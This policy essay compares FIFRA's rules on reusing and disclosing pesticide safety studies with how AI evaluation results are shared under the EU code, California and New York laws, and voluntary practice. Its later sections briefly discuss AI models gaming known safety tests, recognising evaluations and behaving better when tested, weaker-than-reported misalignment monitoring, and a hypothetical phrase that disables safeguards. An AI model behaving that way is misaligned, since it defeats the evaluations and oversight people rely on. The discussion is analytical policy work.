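### Publishing a study without giving it away

A firm that can't block competitors from relying on its safety studies, or charge them for doing so, has good reason to keep the studies secret, because a competitor could use a published one to get approval. Section 10(d) of FIFRA, the US pesticide law, opens to the public information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide, but leaves the rules on exclusivity and compensation in force (text reproduced by FindLaw). A competitor can read a study and learn from it, but still has to wait or pay before relying on it in the US.

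EPA keeps manufacturing processes confidential, along with the identities and amounts of inert ingredients (the parts of a pesticide other than the active ingredient) and the methods for detecting them. It can release this information if it decides disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must normally give the firm thirty days' notice, or at least ten in an emergency, and the firm can go to court to stop the release.

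The right of access begins only after registration, so outside scientists can't use section 10(d) to examine the studies on a new active ingredient before EPA decides whether to approve it, when their criticism might be most useful.

Publication still carries risks for the firm. A competitor may learn which lines of research to avoid, and customers or injured workers may learn about a hazard. Protection against reliance doesn't reduce the second risk, and arguably it shouldn't.

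### Why multinational competitors can't get the full studies

FIFRA's limits on reliance apply only in the US. A company with a copy of a full toxicity study could file it with a regulator abroad without having to wait or pay under FIFRA. If three other countries required the same $20m of tests, a rival could enter all three markets without paying for the tests, unless those countries had protections of their own. Justice O'Connor had this kind of loss in mind when she argued in *Monsanto* that publication can do more damage than EPA's internal use.

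Section 10(g) therefore bars EPA from knowingly giving a firm's data to any business that makes or sells pesticides outside the US, or to its employees or agents, without the firm's consent. Anyone else who wants the data must affirm that they aren't seeking it for such a business and won't pass it on to one, deliberately or through negligence. EPA records who receives the data and tells the firm. Lying in the affirmation can be a crime. According to EPA's *Limitations on Disclosing Pesticide Information* (2025), the agency still offers studies to people who sign. The current form is EPA's *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (2026).

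EPA applies the limit only to information that supports a registration, such as test data. For reports of harmful effects, EPA's *Class Determination 1-99* (1999) allows the agency to release summaries and accounts of incidents to anyone. EPA still needs an affirmation or the firm's consent to release a complete unpublished study, or excerpts detailed enough to replace one.

A university toxicologist can therefore obtain a full study and publish a critique with short excerpts. But according to EPA's *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (1984), it would be unlawful to sign the affirmation while intending to publish the whole study, because a foreign competitor could then file it. EPA took no position on whether section 10(g) restricts people after they receive the data. It warned that some companies argued that the section did and might sue, and suggested taking legal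 advice before publishing.

These limits make outside scrutiny harder. Readers who want to check the toxicologist's critique have to request the study themselves. Scientists at multinational pesticide companies, some of the people best able to spot a weak study, generally can't get it without the owner's permission. In public proceedings on whether a pesticide is harmful, however, EPA can disclose relevant information to anyone.

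Other countries could make section 10(g) largely unnecessary by requiring applicants to prove they have the right to use a study, as REACH generally does. A downloaded report would then be useless for getting approval, and EPA could put full studies online with much less harm to the firms that paid for them. The best argument for keeping the restriction is that the US can't impose that rule on foreign regulators.

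### The duty to report harm

No data right lets a firm hide evidence of harm from EPA. Under section 6(a)(2), a firm must report new harmful effects it learns of after its pesticide is registered. The eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information* (2026) gives it thirty days to report most studies, starting when an employee or agent first learns of the result. The firm must report a toxicity study if, for example, it shows harm at a lower dose or in a different organ than earlier studies did. It must also report serious effects from an unfinished study if it can reasonably attribute them to the chemical.

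A firm need not report results whose authors have acknowledged an error, information EPA already has or certain published work. Exclusivity, compensation rights and confidentiality do not exempt it from reporting. It can mark its report as confidential, but EPA's 1999 determination rejects such claims for most safety information. If a firm finds in year six of exclusivity that its weedkiller damages the liver at half the dose previously known to do so, it has a month to tell EPA, which can then act against competing products too.

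Wagner warned, and Polinsky and Shavell also note, that a duty to report can discourage firms from looking for harm. In the earlier example, an optional $2m study with a one-in-ten chance of revealing a hazard cost the firm $7m on average. Suppose an undiscovered hazard would cost it $30m in claims years later, so that not testing costs $3m on average. If the firm had to report the hazard, it wouldn't test. If it could keep the result private and fix the problem for $5m, testing would cost $2.5m on average, so it would test.

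Allowing secrecy is a risky solution, because a firm that finds a hazard may do nothing about it. Reporting duties don't always work either. Lyndon reports that manufacturers handed in 11,000 old, unpublished studies and reports of adverse reactions during an EPA amnesty between 1991 and 1996. Requiring the test deals more directly with a firm's incentive to avoid bad news by not testing.

### What should firms get for opening their files?

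McGarity and Shapiro proposed that Congress make all testing data public and, in exchange, give data submitters a fixed period in which regulators would not rely on those data for a competitor. Disclosure would let outside scientists check the regulators' reasoning and let consumers decide whether a product's risks were acceptable. McGarity and Shapiro thought compensation was attractive in principle but too hard to administer, and the fight over the butylate award a few years later supports that judgement.

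FIFRA already offered much of this bargain for new active ingredients. But a fixed period of exclusivity can overcompensate companies for best-selling products, as it did in the paediatric programme. A delay imposed by US regulators also doesn't stop a competitor from using published data abroad.

Lyndon objects to treating commercial secrecy and public safety as equal interests to balance. Firms have a legitimate interest in protecting new products, but they may also want to avoid scrutiny, which Lyndon calls "camouflage". The interest in protecting new products tends to fade over time. In one survey Lyndon cites, a common estimate of the useful life of a trade secret or patent was five years, and rivals usually took one to three years to duplicate a major innovation. The wish to avoid scrutiny may grow as evidence of harm builds up.

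Regulators have trouble telling these motives apart. The firm's competitors are best placed to judge whether a secret has commercial value, but an agency can't ask them without risking giving it away. Lyndon would therefore make disclosure of safety information the rule, with only brief exceptions for innovations. One suggestion for still giving firms some protection is a "mini-patent", in which a firm would state the value and lifespan of its work and receive a period of exclusive use that rivals could challenge.

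Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, is more concerned with studies that don't exist. Opening a regulator's files achieves little if nobody has run the important tests. Wagner adds that firms with a lot at stake may spend money to discredit public research. The proposed reforms include standard information requirements, penalties for concealing safety data and more public funding for research.

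Regulators hold extensive safety data on medicines, and Morten and Kapczynski (2021) argue in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* that the FDA should publish its safety and effectiveness data without waiting for requests. Their main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that earned Merck $2bn a year before it was withdrawn because it caused heart attacks and strokes. An FDA official estimated that tens of thousands of people had died. Independent researchers later found signs of the danger in data the FDA had held nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Those researchers knew what to look for, so outsiders with early access might not have spotted the problem as quickly, but without the data they could not look for it at all.

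Morten and Kapczynski would start with all newly approved drugs and a limited number of important older ones. Researchers would have to sign agreements on how they could use the most sensitive data. Morten and Kapczynski argue that the FDA could do this under existing law while protecting privacy and maintaining firms' incentives to innovate. The claim about incentives is easier to defend for drugs than for many other products, because drug makers already have exclusivity that doesn't depend on keeping their trials secret.

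None of these scholars defends permanent secrecy for safety results, but they disagree about what firms are owed for disclosing them. McGarity and Shapiro think the law should offset lost research incentives with a period of protection. Lyndon sees disclosure as a responsibility that comes with selling a risky product. The difference would matter most for a new study of an old chemical. A firm could ask for more protection under McGarity and Shapiro's approach, but under Lyndon's it would have to disclose any risk it found, even if it got nothing in return.

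McGarity and Shapiro wanted all testing data to be public, while Morten and Kapczynski would control the use of the most sensitive files. FIFRA's affirmation is a crude form of such control, but it leaves researchers unsure what they may do with a study once they have it. Clear terms would probably encourage more scrutiny than the present warning that a company might sue.

Wagner's emphasis on missing studies is compatible with disclosing existing ones, and which reform matters more depends on the product. Drug and pesticide regulators require extensive tests, so disclosure would give outsiders a lot to examine. For many industrial chemicals, US law already doesn't protect safety data as confidential, and the larger problem is that firms never produced the data.

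## Who can reuse AI evaluation results under current rules?

A second maker of a weedkiller can rely on the first firm's studies because both sell the same chemical. Rival AI models differ, so a safety test of one shows fairly little about another. Other developers could still use parts of an evaluation, especially the test questions and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities. But the EU's code of practice for AI developers and the safety laws in California and New York don't let a developer demand a rival's evaluations, and they don't require payment for using them.

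### What an evaluation produces

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals attack a power grid. Its staff write or borrow a set of hacking tasks, give the model the tools a skilled attacker would have, and score its attempts. They then use the scores to argue that the model is safe enough to release, perhaps with safeguards.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out what developers should report to the EU's AI Office about such tests. The report covers the results, the tasks, the scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. Someone might want to reuse any of four parts:

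| Part | What it is | Who has most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Scores for one version of a model | Companies building on that model |
| Test set | The questions or tasks, with rules for scoring | Any developer |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full abilities | Any developer |
| Safety argument | The reasoning from the results to the decision to release | The same developer, for a later model |

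A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use that model's evaluation results directly, because its product runs the same model. But the results may understate the risk if the company connects the model to new tools or gives it more computing time. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell such companies about a model's capabilities and limitations, but does not require them to share their full evaluation files.

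A firm that modifies an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, also starts with an exact copy, so the original results hold until the firm changes something. Further training on medical papers might barely change the model's hacking ability but weaken its refusals, so the firm would need to test the safeguards again.

A rival with its own model gets more from the test set and the elicitation method than from the results. A careless test can make a model look safer than it is, so under the EU code, developers are expected to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers. Reusing another developer's method would save a rival much of that work. But the methods are commercially sensitive, because the tools and prompts that improve a model's hacking may also improve its programming.

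Unlike a toxicity study, a test set can stop measuring what it should once it is shared, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. Publishing a test of knowledge about weapons may also be dangerous.

The original developer already owns all four parts, so it can reuse them without needing a right of access. It only needs a regulator to agree that the old evidence can cover a new model.

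### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

The EU code offers a limited version of that agreement. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which dates from 10 July 2025, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

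The code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the code came out, or it completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report.
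- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- The developer has no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
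- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

Suppose a developer releases a cheap model and compares it with its flagship, which has completed the full assessment.

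| Risk | Flagship's score | Cheap model's score | Meets the score condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62% | 71% | No |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55% | 49% | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Loss of control | 38% | 31% | Yes |

If the cheap model meets the other conditions, the developer doesn't have to find independent evaluators for the last three risks, or give outsiders free access to study those risks after release. The developer still has to do both for cyberattacks.

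A model that qualifies on every risk is also exempt from the report updates that the code requires every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report on a qualifying model either, although the code doesn't specify whether the model must qualify on every risk for this exemption.

Unlike a generic drug maker, an AI developer that uses this provision must still run its own tests. It must also send the AI Office a report justifying its use of the provision. The developer mostly saves the cost of having outsiders check its tests.

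A reference model may have little evidence behind it, because a model that was on sale before 10 July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the code's assessment, so long as the developer has no good reason to think it unsafe. The provision is also little help with the models that most need testing, since a model that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessors will fail the score condition for cyberattacks.

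### Can a developer rely on a rival's model?

The code doesn't forbid using a rival's model as the reference. Under the code, a developer is presumed to know enough about its own models and about any model for which it has everything needed to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will rarely meet that standard unless the rival shares its files.

Open-weight models are more promising because their parameters are public, although the details of their training and testing may not be. But to qualify, a model released since July 2025 also needs a safety report at the AI Office. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all released prominent open-weight models, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, so their recent models probably don't qualify.

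If a rival's model did qualify, a developer could rely on it without getting permission or paying, but couldn't make the rival hand over missing information. The code's preamble encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure and mentions agreements to share information, but it requires neither. The AI Office receives the safety reports almost unredacted and must respect their confidentiality.

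As in the weedkiller example, this is free reliance, and only secrecy limits it. A developer that opened its files could save a competitor the cost of outside testing and get nothing in return. The 1972 pesticide law also rewarded secrecy, but the incentive is much weaker for AI developers because a competitor would still have to run its own tests.

Evidence of danger can carry over between developers more easily than evidence of safety. Samwald and colleagues list a serious incident involving a "similar model" among the reasons to update a safety report, and that model can be a rival's. If one company's model helps someone shut down a hospital network, other developers with comparable models may have to review their own conclusions. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped.

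Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers have used the provision, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the developer may not have to publish even a summary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could write the exemption into its safety policy, but it is written for a hypothetical developer.

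Developers may also need the provision less often than their frequent releases suggest. METR quotes Commission guidelines that treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. For an update built from the same run, the developer can keep the parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

### Trade secrets in the California and New York safety laws

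California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they can without revealing the removed information, describe what kind it was and why they removed it.

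Under SB 53, the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret. It could publish its model's scores on hacking tests but withhold the tasks and the elicitation method, which would be more useful to a rival. FIFRA, by contrast, makes most safety results public and protects the firm by limiting other firms' reliance on them.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let developers remove trade secrets from the public copy of their safety protocol, but state officials could ask for a copy redacted only where federal law required it. The bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. These records would have made it easier to check a developer's work and, in principle, to reuse it, but the bill gave competitors no access to them.

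Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with provisions modelled on SB 53, including SB 53's approach to redactions. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither state approves AI models before release, so no regulator there relies on one developer's tests to allow another developer's model onto the market. SB 53 may still lead developers to use similar methods, because their frameworks must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices.

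### X.AI v. Bonta

Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, is now a test of whether AI companies can use *Monsanto* to resist disclosure. It concerns training data, not evaluations, and requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it.

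The governor signed the law in September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026 but applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. The legal research group LawAI points out that, unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a general summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it feared the state would demand more.

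xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. Competitors that knew these things could find the data they were missing and improve their own models. The motion then makes two arguments that the law takes this property without compensation:

- **Appropriation.** The right to exclude others is the core of a trade secret, as the Supreme Court said in *Monsanto*. A law that forces publication destroys that right completely, so a court doesn't need to weigh any other factors.
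- **Expectations.** The company began investing in early 2023, when state and federal law protected trade secrets and nobody had yet introduced the bill. It couldn't have expected California to make it publish them.

*Monsanto* only partly supports the second argument, because xAI relies on general trade secret laws rather than an explicit promise of secrecy like the one in the 1972 pesticide law. xAI's best answer is that the pre-1972 pesticide data, which the Court left unprotected, came from an industry that had long been regulated, while AI was not regulated in 2023. The tobacco companies that defeated Massachusetts's ingredient law also relied on general trade secret protection.

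The takings claim also depends on when xAI released each model. Grok-1 came out in November 2023, before the bill existed, and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the governor signed it. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when the company knew it would have to publish a summary. By *Monsanto*'s reasoning, the claim is strongest for Grok-1 and much weaker for the 2025 models, unless they used datasets that xAI had built earlier. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also describes the law's application to older systems as a possible strength of the claim.

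On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI could sue and that datasets might be trade secrets. But xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing that its own data was unique, its datasets unusually large or small, or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

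The judge therefore did not decide what xAI could reasonably have expected. The company can still try to prove that it has trade secrets by offering more specific evidence, which courts can often receive under seal. His ruling on the takings claim rests on the weakness of xAI's evidence and doesn't establish that California can make companies publish trade secrets without compensation.

xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. The judge thought it too early to find the law vague. On speech, he treated the summaries as commercial information that helps people choose between products, which makes a disclosure rule easier to defend. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood.

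xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI is still pressing the takings claim, although most of the argument on appeal is about speech. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and the law remains in force.

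The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Oregon's drug-price law, which the Supreme Court may review in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, will probably make the takings claim harder to win. But Oregon's law let officials keep secrets confidential, while California's training-data law has no such exception.

A victory for xAI on the takings claim wouldn't necessarily protect evaluations. xAI itself argues that consumers care much more about how a model performs than about its training data, and points out that it already publishes tests of its models, including tests for political bias. It would therefore struggle to claim its published scores as secrets. It could make a better claim for an unpublished test set or elicitation method, but SB 53 already lets it withhold those.

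The speech claim could matter more for evaluations. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on speech could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, while a ruling on takings or vagueness would probably threaten fewer. A broad speech ruling might remove a duty to publish test results, but it wouldn't give developers control over how others use the results they do publish.

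### What developers share voluntarily

Developers have shared some of their evaluation work without any right to payment. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

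This exchange avoided the main difficulty of reusing results, which is judging what a test of one model shows about another, because each company ran its tests directly on the other's model. Neither company had to hand over its test set, although a company can in principle see the questions sent to its models. The EU code addresses that risk for outside evaluators by barring developers from storing or analysing the test runs without permission. The models were already public, so the exercise came too late to inform the decisions to release them.

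Some sharing is private. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can warn each other about a problem without telling the public, but outsiders can't judge how much evaluation evidence members share.

Developers also give away evaluation tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to probe other models for misbehaviour. Rivals can run it on their own models for free. Companies have some reason to share tools even without payment, because a widely used test makes their own results easier to compare and may shape what regulators expect.

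Developers most often share evaluation results in a system card or model card, a report published with a new model. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the xAI case, cites cards from xAI in November 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI in April 2026, and Google DeepMind in May 2026. Developers published cards before any law required it, but SB 53 now obliges the largest developers to release much of the same information. The 2026 cards are therefore weaker evidence of what companies would share by choice. A company building on a model can use its card immediately. A rival can read how many hacking tasks the model solved, but often can't run the same tasks on its own model because many of the tests are private.

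## Would exclusivity or compensation lead AI developers to test more?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give AI developers exclusivity or a right to payment for their evaluation results, so the arguments for and against such rights have to come from pesticides, chemicals and drugs. Those cases suggest that a right to payment could help firms that build on the same open-weight model share the cost of testing it. Such a right probably wouldn't persuade developers to run tests they have reasons to avoid.

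The closest published ideas were developed for purposes other than increasing testing. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) recommends letting developers claim compensation when a law exposes their trade secrets, mainly so that the law survives in court. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race and finds that rewarding developers who follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, make development both faster and safe. But developers in that model are rewarded for safe conduct, whereas a data right would reward them only for evidence that another firm needs.

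### The case for a right to payment

Good evaluations are expensive, and they become too easy as models improve. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR would have had to build more hard tasks to find one. People still have to do that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

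Once a developer publishes a good set of tasks, every competitor can use it for free, and competitors can also learn from the developer's safety reports. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But the published reports usually lack the detail needed to copy the work. Cotra thinks the most urgent need is for companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

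A right to payment might help with both problems. If competitors had to help pay for the tests they relied on, a developer could afford to run more tests and would lose less by publishing the details. FIFRA gives pesticide makers a similar right.

Free riding does less damage in AI, however. In the weedkiller example, free reliance let a new rival into the market, whereas AI developers' rivals are already there. A developer that gives away its tests saves those rivals some money but doesn't create a new competitor.

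Developers also have their own reasons to work on evaluations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that they need tests that will satisfy regulators, and that preparing a model for a test can show them how to make models more capable in general.

### Would anyone have to pay?

A pesticide maker pays for a competitor's study because it can't sell its product without the data. In 2024, AI developers faced no equivalent requirement. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over entry to the market, and finds no such control over AI companies. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) likewise contrasts AI with vaccines, whose makers earn nothing until they show regulators that the product is safe.

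The US has since moved towards such a gate. In mid-2026, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, still worked through voluntary agreements with developers (Tech Policy Press, *The White House wants to vet AI models*). By September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already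 does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

To get a licence, AI developers would need evidence mostly about their own models, because results for a rival's model show little about theirs.

Companies that build products on a closed model need evidence about that exact model, but they already pay its developer for access, and the developer can include the cost of testing in the price. For much the same reason, FIFRA exempts pesticide formulators from paying for data on a registered ingredient they buy.

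The remaining case is firms that download and modify an open-weight model. They may have paid the developer nothing, and a regulator could reasonably accept some of the developer's safety evidence on the original model.

### The most favourable case

Suppose a regulator requires safety evidence for advanced models, including modified ones. A developer spends $5m evaluating an open-weight model, which three firms then modify. The results from $3m of that testing still apply to their versions. The other $2m paid for tests of safeguards that the modifications may have weakened, so each firm has to repeat those tests.

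If the four firms split the $3m equally, each bears $0.75m and the developer recovers $2.25m, which reduces the net cost of its own evaluation to $2.75m. The table shows how the result changes with the number of firms and the amount of evidence that still holds.

| Situation | Developer recovers | Developer's remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms, $3m of evidence still holds | $2.25m | $2.75m |
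| One firm, $3m still holds | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| Nine firms, $3m still holds | $2.7m | $2.3m |
| Three firms, $1m still holds | $0.75m | $4.25m |
| The regulator doesn't require the evidence | $0 | $5m |

However many firms join, the developer can't recover more than $3m under this rule, so it always bears at least $2m.

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding repeated tests. If each of the three firms would otherwise have repeated the $3m of tests, sharing saves them $9m of work for $2.25m, leaving them $6.75m better off. That is a good reason to let them rely on the original evidence, but a weaker reason to expect the developer to test more, because it has to evaluate the model anyway if it wants approval.

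The payment changes the developer's decision only if the developer values releasing the model at between $2.75m and $5m before testing costs. Few companies that can train an advanced model would value its release that low. A university group or nonprofit might, especially if it gives the model away and earns little from it.

Even then, the developer might waive its right to compensation. Companies often release open-weight models to attract users, and a $0.75m bill could drive a small firm to a model whose developer charges nothing. A legislature could exempt small firms or base payments on revenue, but the developer would then recover less.

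### How long would the right need to last?

Ten years of exclusivity or twelve years of compensation would outlast almost any AI model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. On METR's largely software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, so a test that is hard for this year's models may be easy for next year's.

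Evidence about an open-weight model lasts somewhat longer because its parameters don't change. The evidence can still go out of date if people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Firms that want to build on the best available model will also move to a newer one.

Suppose the three firms in the example apply three, nine and fifteen months after the developer files its evidence. With a one-year term, only the first two pay. They and the developer split the $3m cost equally, so the developer recovers $2m. With a twelve-year term, the third firm would pay too, but the developer would recover only $0.25m more. The extra eleven years add little for the developer and could make later users pay for evidence that the regulator no longer trusts.

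### Tests that must stay secret

Test sets carry over between companies' models better than results do, but a published set can end up in the training data for later models, which spoils the test. A company can also train directly on the questions or close imitations of them.

Training a model on a known safety test can make a dangerous model look safe. If a test consists of 200 known requests for help with a crime, a developer can train its model to refuse all 200, but a slightly different request might still work. Cotra similarly argues that when models are tested on whether they share their developers' goals, it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or taught it to game the test.

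Models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety assessment the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes. A widely published test is probably easier for a model to recognise.

Testers therefore withhold some of their test material. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that TRAINS, a US government testing group, has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use. CAISI has combined nine public benchmarks with an internal test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language.

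A developer could still earn money from a secret test by letting an independent body run it on other companies' models. If a test cost $2m to build and the body could use it on eight models before it stopped being useful, a fee of $250,000 per model would cover the cost. The questions could stay secret until the body replaced them, and it could then publish the old ones.

The owner can already keep the questions secret and charge for their use by contract, without a new property right. But this arrangement needs customers, which a regulator could create by requiring a test of that kind.

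The independent body would also have to check the quality of the test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* warns that developers may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. A developer selling tests to its competitors would also be tempted to choose tasks that its own models do well.

### Evidence that developers withhold

Evidence that developers leave out of public reports can change how safe their models look. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. They based their review on Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than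 the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

A regulator or competitor that relied only on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. If AI developers ever get a right to charge for evidence, they should first have to show the complete file to the regulator or an independent reviewer, so that they can't sell the reassuring parts and withhold the rest.

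Whether a right to payment would make developers publish more depends on why they keep the evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

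A limit on reliance doesn't address that concern. A competitor mainly wants a weedkiller study so it can get a copy approved, but an AI company that reads about a rival's research methods can use them to build a better model without citing anything to a regulator. A right to payment might still lead developers to share some evidence, such as the results of routine safety tests, which are useful to a competitor mainly because they save it the cost of running the tests itself.

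Independent review can address some of the secrecy without creating an exclusivity or compensation right. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its November assessment and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

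*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praises an earlier version of this approach, in which METR saw the confidential evidence and checked that Anthropic had good reason to withhold it. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR also withholds some of its own material. Cotra notes that it published an appendix on how it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code.

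### What happens when a test finds a hazard

A right to payment does little to encourage testing by a developer that fears a bad result. Suppose the $5m evaluation is optional for the developer, but firms that modify the model will need the evidence. Suppose also that the evaluation has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a hazard, and that the discovery would cost the developer $30m in delays and repairs it would otherwise avoid. The evaluation then costs the developer $8m on average, with $5m for the work and $3m for the risk of finding a hazard.

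If the three firms pay their $2.25m only when the results are good, the developer can expect about $2m from them, which lowers its average cost to $6m. If they must pay whatever the result, the average cost falls to $5.75m. Neither arrangement covers the cost of the work, let alone the risk. The paediatric programme also gave rewards regardless of the result, but they were often worth many times the cost of the trials.

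Even if a developer is paid to test, the results could also be used against it in court. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes a similar problem with training data, where disclosure can make a lawsuit more likely. It suggests that legal authorities consider a safe harbour (protection from some legal consequences) for companies that give regulators and the public the information they need.

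A safe harbour for evaluations would have to be narrow. If a developer promptly reported a hazard, it might stop a plaintiff from using that report as proof of negligence, but it shouldn't excuse a developer that found a hazard and released the model unchanged.

Exclusivity could increase the harm from a dangerous discovery. Suppose a developer finds a short phrase that turns off the safeguards in its own model and probably in three competitors' models. If exclusivity covered the finding, the regulator might need the developer's permission to use it against the other three. The developer could fix its own model and let its competitors suffer the damage. Any AI data right would therefore need FIFRA's rule that a regulator can immediately use evidence of harm against any product.

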